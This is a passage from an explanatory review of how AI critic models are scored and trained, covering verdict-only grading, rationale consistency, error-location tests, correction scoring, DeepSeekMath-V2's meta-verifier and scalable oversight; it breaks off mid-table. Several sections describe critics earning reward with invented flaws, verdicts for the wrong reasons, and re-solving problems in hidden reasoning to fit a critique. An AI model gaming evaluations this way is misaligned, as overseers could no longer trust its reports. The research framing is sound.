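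Pisupati and colleagues graded only the steps that critics flagged, so their results don't show how many errors the critics missed. This grading method favors critics that flag few steps. Qwen3-235B had the highest share of fully correct flags, but it made only 148 of them, compared with 250 for gpt-oss-120b with high reasoning.

#### Partial credit for proof critiques

For mathematical proofs, Kong and colleagues scored the same critics twice, once on their verdicts alone and once on their verdicts and reasons. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each critique with the experts' notes and gave it one of four grades:

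| Grade | Credit | When it applies to an invalid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | The critic finds all the errors that matter and raises no significant false objections |
| Basic match | 0.75 | It finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false objections |
| Poor match | 0.5 | It rejects the proof but misses the first fatal error, or mixes in serious false objections |
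| Wrong verdict | 0 | It accepts the proof |

One of the proofs tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle but never proves that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error. An earlier step also mixes up two conventions for plus and minus signs, which is easy to fix. A critic that identifies both errors earns 1, and one that identifies only the fatal error earns 0.75. A critic that rejects the proof only because of the signs earns 0.5, even though it missed the fatal error.

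Checking the models' reasons as well as their verdicts lowered the average score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points. GPT-5.5-xhigh's score fell from 73.3 to 55.1, a drop of about a quarter. A correct rejection with a poor reason still earns half credit, so this drop does not equal the share of correct rejections that lacked a sound reason.

The share of GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections that had poor reasons could be anywhere from zero to about 50%, because the scores show only an average credit of 0.75 per correct rejection (55.1 divided by 73.3). That average would result if every rejection were a basic match, or if half were exact matches and half had poor reasons.

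The scores that Kong and colleagues compared with skill at proving theorems are also average credits. The score of 32.5 for gpt-oss-120b on invalid doctoral-level proofs is therefore not the exact share that it rejected for a sound reason.

Scores on valid proofs hardly changed when grading included the critic's reasons, because a critic that accepts a valid proof has no error to identify. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 78.9 either way.

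The automatic grader agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. Its task was fairly easy because it only had to compare a critique with the experts' notes, not examine the proof. But if a critic found a real error that the experts had overlooked, the grader would count it as a false objection. The experts had to record every error up to and including the first fatal one, which makes such omissions less likely.

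### Matching a critic's reasons to a person's

When a model chooses the better of two texts, there may be no single fatal error to find. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure for this case called rationale consistency, the share of a person's reasons that the model also gives.

The researchers started from a public dataset in which people had compared two responses and explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into a list of separate points, keeping concrete ones such as "response A exceeds the length limit" and dropping vague or repeated ones. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand and found them faithful to the original explanations. They kept only comparisons with three to seven points.

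The model being tested lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model compares every human reason with every model reason and gives each pair a match score from 0 to 1. A vague reason that mentions no specific problem scores 0. Then:

- *n* is the number of human reasons for the comparison.
- *S* is the highest total match score possible when each reason, human or model, belongs to at most one pair.
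- Rationale consistency = the average of *S* / *n* over all comparisons.

Each reason can match only once, so a model cannot earn credit several times for one broad statement. For example, "response A ignores the instructions" might partly match three human reasons, but it can count towards only one.

In one comparison, the user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a "count limit 100". The annotator preferred response B and gave four reasons:

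- Response A never mentions the name Tips.
- Response A uses hashtags, which do not suit ads.
- Response A's ads are longer than 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose response B, so their verdicts were equally good. But o3 gave three of the four reasons, for a score of 0.75, while o3-mini gave none. The smaller model praised response B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but didn't check whether response A's ads were too long.

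This example was typical of the two models. Over the whole test, their verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. There was a similar difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and their experiments do not test for pretence. For example, a model that praises emoji may have failed to count the characters.

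#### What a score of 0.4 means

Rationale consistency measures recall, the share of the human reasons that the model gave, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. A model that gives two of four human reasons scores 0.5 whether its other reasons are true or false.

The human lists are also incomplete, since people tend to write down only what they noticed or found important. Someone else who preferred the same response might have given different reasons. It is hard to say how far 0.4 is from a good score without knowing how well one person's reasons match another's. The limit of five reasons also lowers the highest possible score when the human list is longer. If the list has seven reasons, a perfect model can match at most five, for a score of 0.71.

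The human reasons are also not always clearly right. In the ads example, the user did not say whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words. Response A's ads contain about 65 words in total, so they exceed 100 characters but not 100 words. A model that read the limit as words would lose credit for not raising an objection that was false under that reading. A preference between two texts depends on such interpretations, unlike the invalidity of a proof with a fatal error.

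These problems affect all models, so they matter less for the comparison between o3 and o3-mini. They could still skew it if one model tends to notice the kinds of things the annotators noticed, while the other makes equally true points that they left out. The ads example suggests a real difference in quality, because o3-mini relied on response B's own heading, but one example can't show how often this happened.

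The researchers tested whether the scores depended on which model did the matching. Scores from a relatively weak model and a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, were almost identical (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit). This shows that the measure is repeatable, but the two models could still make the same mistakes, and the test did not compare their matches with human ones.

The researchers also repeated the experiment on 207 comparisons of creative writing, with different annotators. Three people labeled each comparison, and the researchers discarded any on which the three disagreed. The models' ranking was similar to the original, with a correlation of 0.85. The difference between strong and weak models is therefore unlikely to come from the habits of one group of annotators.

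### Whether critics keep their order

In these studies, many right verdicts come with poor or incomplete reasons, so a right verdict doesn't show that the critique is sound and complete. Scoring critics on their verdicts alone could still rank them correctly if checking their reasons lowers all their scores by similar amounts.

The results for proofs appear to support using verdicts to rank critics. The order of the 11 critics barely changed when Kong and colleagues also checked the reasons behind the verdicts. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.94 for balanced F1 and 0.93 for scores on invalid proofs alone.

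But the scoring system partly guarantees this agreement. Every right rejection earns at least half credit, so a critic with many right rejections gets a high score even if its reasons are poor. Changing the credits from 1, 0.75 and 0.5 to 1, 0.5 and 0 removes this guarantee, because a rejection with a poor reason then earns nothing. The new score is twice the published score minus the verdict-only score. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, that is 2 × 55.1 − 73.3 = 36.9.

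The table shows all three scores on invalid proofs.

| Critic | Verdict only | Reasons checked, as published | Reasons checked, no credit for poor ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-high | 73.8 | 53.6 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 41.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 36.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2 | 43.0 | 30.8 |
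| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 29.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 38.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 32.1 |

When poor reasons earn no credit, the ranking's correlation with the verdict-only ranking falls from 0.93 to about 0.69. GPT-5.5-high drops from first place to sixth, and Claude Opus 4.8 rises from last to seventh. The six critics with the best verdicts still score highest, but in a different order, and the gaps between most of them are too small to mean much.

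Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few invalid proofs, but when it did, its reasons usually matched the experts'. It received an average credit of 0.92 for each correct rejection, so at most about 15% of those rejections had poor reasons. Its reasons may have matched so often because it rejected only proofs with obvious errors, which are easier to explain.

*PRIMEAPE* gives a similar result. The correlation is about 0.72 between the models' rankings on verdicts and on coverage of the annotators' reasons, again calculated from the published scores. The verdict scores come from a test in which the models gave no reasons, so the two rankings don't describe exactly the same responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best verdicts, but Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage despite ranking fifth on verdicts.

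#### Checking reasons without a human list

Another way to check a critic's reasons is to plant the error, so that its location and type are known in advance. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *RealCritic*'s) did this with pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant. Both conversations in a pair draw on the same documents about machine learning, biomedicine or finance. In one of them, the assistant makes a single mistake of one of seven types, such as contradicting itself, inventing an answer or refusing a question that the documents answer.

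The critic earns credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the turn that contains the mistake, and which of seven types of mistake it is. For conversations with five turns, random guessing would succeed once in 70 attempts (2 × 5 × 7), compared with once in two if only the verdict were graded. This makes the scores easier to interpret, because lucky guesses inflate them much less.

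The researchers tested 21 models and rated them on the Elo scale used for chess players. The best and worst were nearly 1,200 points apart. On the usual version of this scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, the best model's odds would be almost a thousand times those of the worst. Weaker models tended to report the same type of mistake for every conversation.

Tang, Liu and colleagues also ranked the models without requiring them to identify the right type of mistake, and the order was stable. This gives some support to simpler scoring, but it doesn't show that verdicts alone would produce the same ranking, because the scoring still included one requirement beyond a correct verdict.

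Planting the error avoids the problem of incomplete human lists only if the conversations contain no other flaws. The researchers used a model to check that each mistake appeared in the intended turn and that the documents supported every other claim. This model was given the intended answer, so its task was easier than the critics'. Human reviewers still found mislabeled pairs, mainly among those hardest for the critics, so the researchers removed the very hardest pairs. This made the labels more reliable but may also have removed some difficult pairs that were correctly labeled.

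Requiring an exact match can also penalize a sound critique. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, and the assistant assumes one meaning and answers with figures that aren't in the documents. A critic could describe the problem accurately but choose "invented an answer" when the label is "failed to ask for clarification". It would then score zero, the same as a critic that preferred the wrong conversation.

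## Scoring a critique by the error it locates or the correction it leads to

A critic that rejects an answer can also name the first wrong step. If experts have already marked that step, a program can check the critic's choice as easily as it checks a verdict. Researchers have also scored critiques by whether the critic can correct the answer, and by whether the critique helps a person find flaws.

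### How much a guess earns

In a location test, the critic must either name the first wrong step exactly or say that there is no error. The table shows the scores that three ways of guessing would get on a test where every answer has ten steps and half of the answers are correct.

| Way of guessing | Wrong answers credited, verdict only | Wrong answers credited, exact step | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, exact step |
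|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin, then name a random step | 50% | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Flip a coin, then always name step 2, where 40% of the first errors are | 50% | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Reject everything and name a random step | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A critic that rejects a wrong answer by coin flip gets on average a tenth as much credit if it must also identify the wrong step. Scoring by location makes no difference on correct answers, where a coin flip is still right half the time.

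The second row matters because first errors often cluster. In ProcessBench, many first errors on the easier problems fall within the first four steps. They cluster even more in *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents doing scientific work. Among the 116 records with an error, always naming the first step was right 68.1% of the time, compared with about 7% for a random step, partly because the agents' first real action was usually a tool call. A location score therefore means little without a comparison to the best fixed guess.

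### The first location tests

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for simple tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. In one, the model leaves "hypochlorite" out of its list in the fourth step, but its final answer includes the word and is correct. A critic earned credit only if it identified the fourth step as the location of the error.

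GPT-4, the best of five models, was right on 52.9% of the chains, while PaLM 2 reached 24.7% at most. The tasks were not hard for people, since annotators with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

The models were more likely to find errors in a sound chain of reasoning when they judged each step separately, and even more likely when they also reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgment gives the model another chance to object. For example, a critic that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps would accept a correct ten-step answer only about 60% of the time.

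ProcessBench applied the same exact-step rule to 3,400 solutions to math problems and scored critics by balanced F1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.2 on school mathematics to 53.5 on the hardest olympiad problems.

Experts also agree less often on where an error is than on the absence of errors. On the hardest problems that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts all agreed on 80.1% of the correct solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. A critic can therefore lose points for naming a step that some experts would also have chosen.

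### Location scores of stronger models

Hard2Verify makes it possible to compare verdicts and locations from the same output. In one version of the test, the critic labels every step as right or wrong. The solution counts as rejected if any step is labeled wrong, and the first such step is the critic's location. The published averages fit 158 wrong solutions and 42 correct ones, which gives these counts:

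| Critic | Wrong solutions rejected | First error located | Share of rejections with the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 122 | 67 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 41% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected almost the same number of wrong solutions, but GPT-5 located the first error in 26 more of them. Scoring only the verdicts would have hidden most of this difference.

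Most of the critics that Pandit and colleagues describe as worse than chance at locating errors did much better than chance. The paper compares their scores with a guessing baseline of 50, which suits a verdict of correct or incorrect. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so flipping a coin to decide whether a solution has an error and then picking a step at random would give a balanced F1 of about 10.

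The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Asking directly for the first wrong step, instead of a label for every step, lowered balanced F1 from 62.8 to 52.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised it from 33.6 to 45.2 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

Newer models show a similar gap. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 350 olympiad proofs and 200 university-level proofs. The table shows the share of all proofs, correct and wrong, that each model judged accurately.

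| Critic | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, exact step | University, verdict | University, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |

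GPT-5.4 rejected 189 of the 197 wrong olympiad proofs and correctly identified the faulty step in 133 (70%) of those 189. This is close to GPT-5's 72% on Hard2Verify.

These results may understate what the models can do. The prompt let them reply only with a label, and in a cost test GPT-5.4 used about 900 tokens per proof, including the proof itself, so it can't have reasoned much. On the other hand, GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and a current model's mistakes would probably be harder to find.

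Wang and colleagues then built a system that splits a proof into smaller steps and translates the suspicious ones into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With this help, GPT-5.4 again rejected 189 of the wrong olympiad proofs but named the right step in 146. Its critiques had improved even though it caught no more of the wrong proofs. The system also reduced the number of correct proofs it rejected from 33 to 14, but it used about 137 times as many tokens.

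### When the first error is not the one that matters

Tests require the model to find the first error in a solution because later steps are hard to label. If a solution wrongly gives *x* as 2 and then does valid algebra with that value, the later steps could be labeled correct because the algebra is valid, or wrong because they rely on the wrong value.

But the first error may be trivial. Suppose an answer to the razor problem misnames the buyer as Hannah in its first line and wrongly charges for both packs in its second. A critic that names the second line has found the only error that changes the price, but it scores zero if the annotator marked the first line. Kong and colleagues found that trivial errors often come before the fatal one in model-written proofs. *FaithSieve* reduces the problem by marking the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable and ignoring errors that a reader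 could repair.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step may look plausible until its consequences appear, so a critic that checks steps in order may reject a later step instead. A person reading that critique could still trace the problem back to its source, but an exact-step score gives no partial credit.

*FALAT* (2026), a method for finding out why an AI agent failed, separates these cases. It sorts suspicious steps into root causes, steps that carry an earlier error forward, symptoms, and contributing steps that would not have caused the failure alone. It also takes into account whether correcting a step would change the final output, which makes the second pack matter but not the buyer's name.

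A critic can find the right place without recognizing the error, as Zhang and Beheshti found with medical notes. When their models flagged both the correct and the faulty version of a note, they had cited the faulty sentence in 42–87% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. On one dataset the figure was 69%, compared with 12.6% for a random choice. A location test therefore needs to include correct answers, so that a critic loses points for always picking the most important step. Even then, the test doesn't check the explanation, so a critic can get credit for flagging the right step for the wrong reason.

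### Scoring the corrected answer

Knowing where an error is makes it easier to correct. In a second experiment, Tyen and colleagues took chains of thought in which PaLM 2 had made a mistake, and cut each one off just before its first faulty step. PaLM 2 then wrote a different step and continued to a new answer.

| Starting point for the new attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
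|---|---|---|
| The marked mistake | 18–44% | 0–11% |
| A random location | 5–22% | 7–16% |

(The ranges cover five tasks. The figures for spoiled answers are rough, because each task had only about 45 to 90 right answers.)

The random location shows how much a second attempt achieves without information about the error. PaLM 2 did considerably better with the true location but still repaired fewer than half of the wrong answers. The model never read or wrote a critique, so the experiment doesn't show that it understood its mistakes.

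*RealCritic* scores the critique and the correction together. The critic reads a question and an answer, examines the answer step by step, and writes a revised answer. The score is the share of revised answers that are correct. In self-critique, Tang and colleagues compare this score with the accuracy of the model's first answers. In cross-critique, they compare it with 50%, because about half of the 2,093 given answers were already correct.

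The given answers were chosen to be hard to judge. Each wrong answer came from the strongest available model that got the question wrong, and each correct answer came from the weakest model that got it right. The questions came from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice datasets. The table shows average accuracy over all eight.

| Model | First answer | After self-critique | Change in points | After cross-critique |
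|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | +3.3 | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | −1.8 | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | −4.3 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | −4.6 | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | −5.1 | 58.7% |

Only o1-mini gained on average from critiquing its own answers, and that gain depended on two datasets. Its largest improvements were 24.0 points on College Math and 19.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Without those two, its average change would be −2.9 points. Its first answers on both were unusually poor. On ARC they scored 68.1%, while every other model scored at least 86%. Self-critique brought o1-mini roughly level with the others, which may mean that it recovered from badly presented answers more than from faulty reasoning.

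All six models lost accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, two sets of multiple-choice science questions. o1-mini lost 23.1 points on GPQA and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM. Tang and colleagues suggest that critiquing answers to these questions takes specialist knowledge. The prompt may also have contributed, because it describes the task as a math problem with a student's solution.

#### Right answers that revision spoils

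The average change combines two opposite effects, since self-critique can correct wrong answers and also spoil right ones. On ARC, o1-mini's self-critique corrected wrong answers on about 26% of the questions and spoiled right answers on about 6%. Most of the other models corrected fewer than 5%, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

Cross-critique corrected more answers, because more of the given answers were wrong, but it also turned more correct answers into wrong ones. On GPQA and MMLU-STEM, the latter happened on 15–30% of all questions. Since only half of the given answers were correct, this means the critics spoiled 30–60% of the correct answers.

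A verdict score would also count these as false rejections, but the correction score shows how much harm they do in practice. A critic that left every answer unchanged would have scored 50% in cross-critique, only five points below GPT-4o.

#### Solving the problem again

The main objection to scoring corrections is that a critic can ignore the given answer, solve the problem from scratch and earn full credit for a critique that didn't contribute to the correction. In *RealCritic*, this shortcut would often have raised the score. Four of the six models were more accurate when they answered the questions directly than when they critiqued and revised another model's answers. GPT-4o, for example, scored 58.6% when answering directly and 55.1% when critiquing and revising.

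To prevent this, Tang and colleagues prompted the critic to keep the original steps up to the first error and continue from there. They also wrote a check that uses another model, Qwen2.5-32B, to detect critics that solve the problem first or sidestep the errors they have named. When experts read a sample of 100 critiques, 98 followed the required format, so Tang and colleagues made the check optional.

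This is good evidence that the critics wrote their output in the right order, but weaker evidence that the critique produced the correction, because the check covers only the visible text. A reasoning model such as o1-mini can solve the problem in its hidden chain of thought, compare the results, and then write a critique that fits.

Scoring the error's location as well would make the shortcut of solving the problem again less useful. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct solution. A critic that has solved the problem again is in much the same position, since it can detect that the answer is wrong but still has to find the error. The *RealCritic* prompt already includes an instruction to give the number of the first wrong step, but this number doesn't affect the score.

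Another remedy is to judge the repair instead of the final answer, as *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* did in its audit of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had not seen the reference answers. The 48 audited cases, adjusted to represent all 3,197, give an estimate that about 90% of the reported errors were real and 85% of the repairs to real errors were valid. These figures suggest that current models are much better at correction than those of 2024, though the two tests are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra examined only solutions already known to be wrong, so it could not have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

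### Whether critiques help people find flaws

A critique can be useful to a person even if the critic can't correct the answer. Researchers measure this by comparing reviewers who see critiques with reviewers who don't. When Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries in 2022, reviewers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied a critic that OpenAI had trained to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to remove false objections.

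Counting only the real flaws that people find would miss the false ones that a critic leads them to report. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 100 planted flaws alone and 60 with a critic's help, but the critic also leads them to report 30 flaws that don't exist. The count would rise by half, even though a third of the flaws they now report are false.

The result also depends on who the reviewers are. An expert may gain little from a critique of an easy answer, while a beginner may believe a false objection that an expert would dismiss. Some newer experiments replace the human reviewer with a weaker model, which is cheaper. In one of these, the debate study by Elasky and colleagues, the benefit varied widely between judges and tasks. The things that mislead a weak model may differ from those that mislead a person, so the model's gains are only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

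### Comparing the measures

Correction scoring takes less human work than the other alternatives to verdict scoring, because it needs only an answer key. Location scoring needs experts to read the answers once, and a program can then score any number of critics. Tests with human reviewers need new work from the reviewers for every critic.

| Measure | What it needs | What it rewards | How a critic can score well without a sound critique |
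|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A correct or incorrect label for each answer | Accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones | Guess, or solve the problem and compare the results |
| Location | Answers divided into steps, with the first error marked by experts | Naming the exact step | Name a step where errors are common, or blame the right step for the wrong reason |
| Correction | The correct final answer | Repairing wrong answers and leaving right ones alone | Ignore the given answer and solve the problem again |
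| Help to people | Reviewers with and without the critiques, and a way to confirm the flaws they report | Real flaws that people would otherwise miss | Raise many objections and rely on the reviewers to discard the false ones |

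## Training critics on verdicts alone and on critiques

Developers also use scores like these as rewards when they train critics by reinforcement learning. A flaw in the score does more harm in training than in a test. For example, scoring only verdicts makes a test overrate critics that invent reasons, but in training it can produce such critics.

In the razor example, critique A points out the free pack, while critique B wrongly claims that Heather can use her coupon twice. Both end in "incorrect", so both would earn full reward, and training would strengthen them equally. A verdict reward favors checking the answer over taking a shortcut only when checking leads to correct verdicts more often.

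### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified this problem while training a critic of mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with an earlier model, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs:

- **1:** complete and rigorous, with every step justified.
- **0.5:** sound overall, with minor errors or missing details.
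- **0:** fatally flawed.

The critic writes an analysis that lists any flaws in the proof, then gives a score on the same scale. This score is its verdict, with three levels instead of two. At first, the reward was the product of two numbers:

- Format reward = 1 if the output has the required layout, and 0 if not
- Score reward = 1 − |critic's score − experts' score|

For example, a critic that scores a proof 0.5 when the experts scored it 0 earns a reward of 0.5. This formula doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true. Shao and colleagues realized that a critic could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and reporting flaws that don't exist.

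To solve this, the researchers built a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis, and grades the analysis. Experts first graded a set of analyses by hand, and the researchers trained the model to match those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are false and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis that reports no false flaws gets 1, unless the score it gives the proof doesn't fit the flaws or its wording is inaccurate, in which case it gets 0.5.

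The critic's new reward is the product of all three numbers:

- Reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification grade

The table applies these rules to a proof that has a fatal error and that the experts scored 0. It covers the case where the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the critic reports | Critic's score | Score reward | Meta-verification grade | Combined reward |
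|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a real but minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The old reward would have given full marks to the critic that reported only an invented error. The new one gives it nothing.

### Better analyses with the same score accuracy

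With the new reward, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. This is direct evidence that verdict accuracy does not determine critique quality.

An average score of 0.85 means that between 15% (if all the faulty analyses got 0) and 30% (if they all got 0.5) of the analyses had something wrong with them. The share was probably higher among analyses that reported flaws, because an analysis that reports none can't lose marks for false objections. With an average of 0.96, the overall share is between 4% and 8%.

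The meta-verifier that graded this improvement was also used to reward the critic during training, so some of the rise could come from analyses that earn higher grades without being more accurate. The 0.85 figure is less open to this doubt, because the earlier critic's reward did not include the meta-verifier's grades. The figure suggests that training on scores alone had left a substantial share of analyses faulty.

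### Whether rewarding reasons improves verdicts

Rewarding good critiques did not change DeepSeek's score accuracy, but it may have improved verdicts in another experiment. Kong and colleagues trained two versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B to judge proofs, rewarding one only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons too. They tested both on 94 proofs not used in training and scored only the verdicts. The table also shows the effect of three later, cumulative additions.

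| Critic | Accuracy on valid proofs | Accuracy on invalid proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| More expert-labeled proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Acceptance only if eight verdicts agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |

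Rewarding the reasons raised accuracy on invalid proofs by 4.8 points and balanced F1 by 2.6. If about half of the 94 proofs were invalid, 4.8 points is about two proofs, so chance could explain that gain.

The training data mattered much more. Most of the expert-labeled proofs were wrong, so the critic learned to reject too many proofs. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair wrong proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data as correct examples. Balanced F1 rose by 12.7 points.

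Their reward was also more lenient than DeepSeek's. It kept the half credit for critiques that correctly rejected an answer but gave poor reasons, so training discouraged made-up criticisms less strongly. Because this test scored only verdicts, it doesn't show how much the critic's reasons improved.

### Reasons that get worse during training

Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, measured how training changes a critic's reasons. They trained Qwen3 models to choose the better of two responses and list their reasons. One version received a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other received that reward multiplied by a score for its reasons, so a wrong verdict still received 0.

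The score for reasons is average precision, a measure from research on search engines. To calculate it:

1. Go down the model's list of reasons and stop at each one that matches a human reason.
2. At each stop, find the share of the model's reasons so far that match.
3. Add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons.

Suppose a person gave four reasons and the model gives five, of which the first and third match. The score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. An invented reason therefore lowers the score only if it comes before a matching one.

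The table shows the effect on rationale consistency, the share of the human reasons that the model also gave.

| Training | General preferences | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the critics' reasons worse than before training. The combined reward raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37% on data like the training data, but only slightly on creative writing.

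The two versions earned almost identical verdict rewards throughout training, so a developer who watched only those rewards would not have noticed that one version's reasons were getting worse.

Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to classify the flaws in the reasons. Before training, 17.8% of the reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. Training on verdicts alone raised this to 62.0%, while training with the combined reward reduced it to 0.05%. The researchers suggest that the model stopped checking carefully because superficial cues earned about the same reward with less work.

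The combined reward also led to better verdicts on two other tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdicts | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

A likely explanation is that superficial cues work well on familiar data but less well on new tasks. Training on critiques as well as verdicts also helped when the researchers used the larger critics to train a chatbot. The chatbot scored 69.1% on creative writing with the critic trained on both, and 62.0% with the critic trained on verdicts alone. On difficult general requests, the difference was about two points, within the margin of error.

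Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasons. The method also needs human-written reasons for every training example, which are expensive to collect.

#### Multiplying the rewards or keeping them separate

Multiplying the two rewards means that a critic that gives the wrong verdict earns nothing for its reasons, so it learns little about finding flaws until its verdicts are fairly accurate. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested separate rewards with critics that judge whether an image matches its description and, if it doesn't, draw a box around the error.

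In one method, critics were rewarded only for the verdict on some training examples and only for the box on others. One critic's verdict accuracy was 66.8% with these separate rewards and 66.1% when the two rewards were multiplied. Another critic's accuracy was 68.0% with separate rewards and 67.1% with multiplied ones. These gains are too small to settle which method is better.

### Who checks the checker

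An obvious objection to meta-verification is that the meta-verifier, like the critic it checks, may be wrong and need a checker of its own, and so on without end.

Shao and colleagues reply that confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one. A critic has to check every line of the razor answer against the problem to find the mistake, while a checker only has to reread the sentence about the sale to confirm critique A. If checking does get easier at each level, a developer can have experts grade a sample and stop adding levels when the remaining errors are rare enough.

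The DeepSeek paper gives no figures for this claim, but an earlier experiment tested a similar claim. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 in each of five subjects. Some participants answered a question directly. Others answered it after critiquing two people's answers, or after reading two people's answers and critiquing two critiques of them.

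The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct. The last column shows the best result from a simple vote among answers or first-level critiques, using about as much total work as critiquing the critiques.

| Subject | Answering directly | Critiquing answers | Critiquing critiques | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
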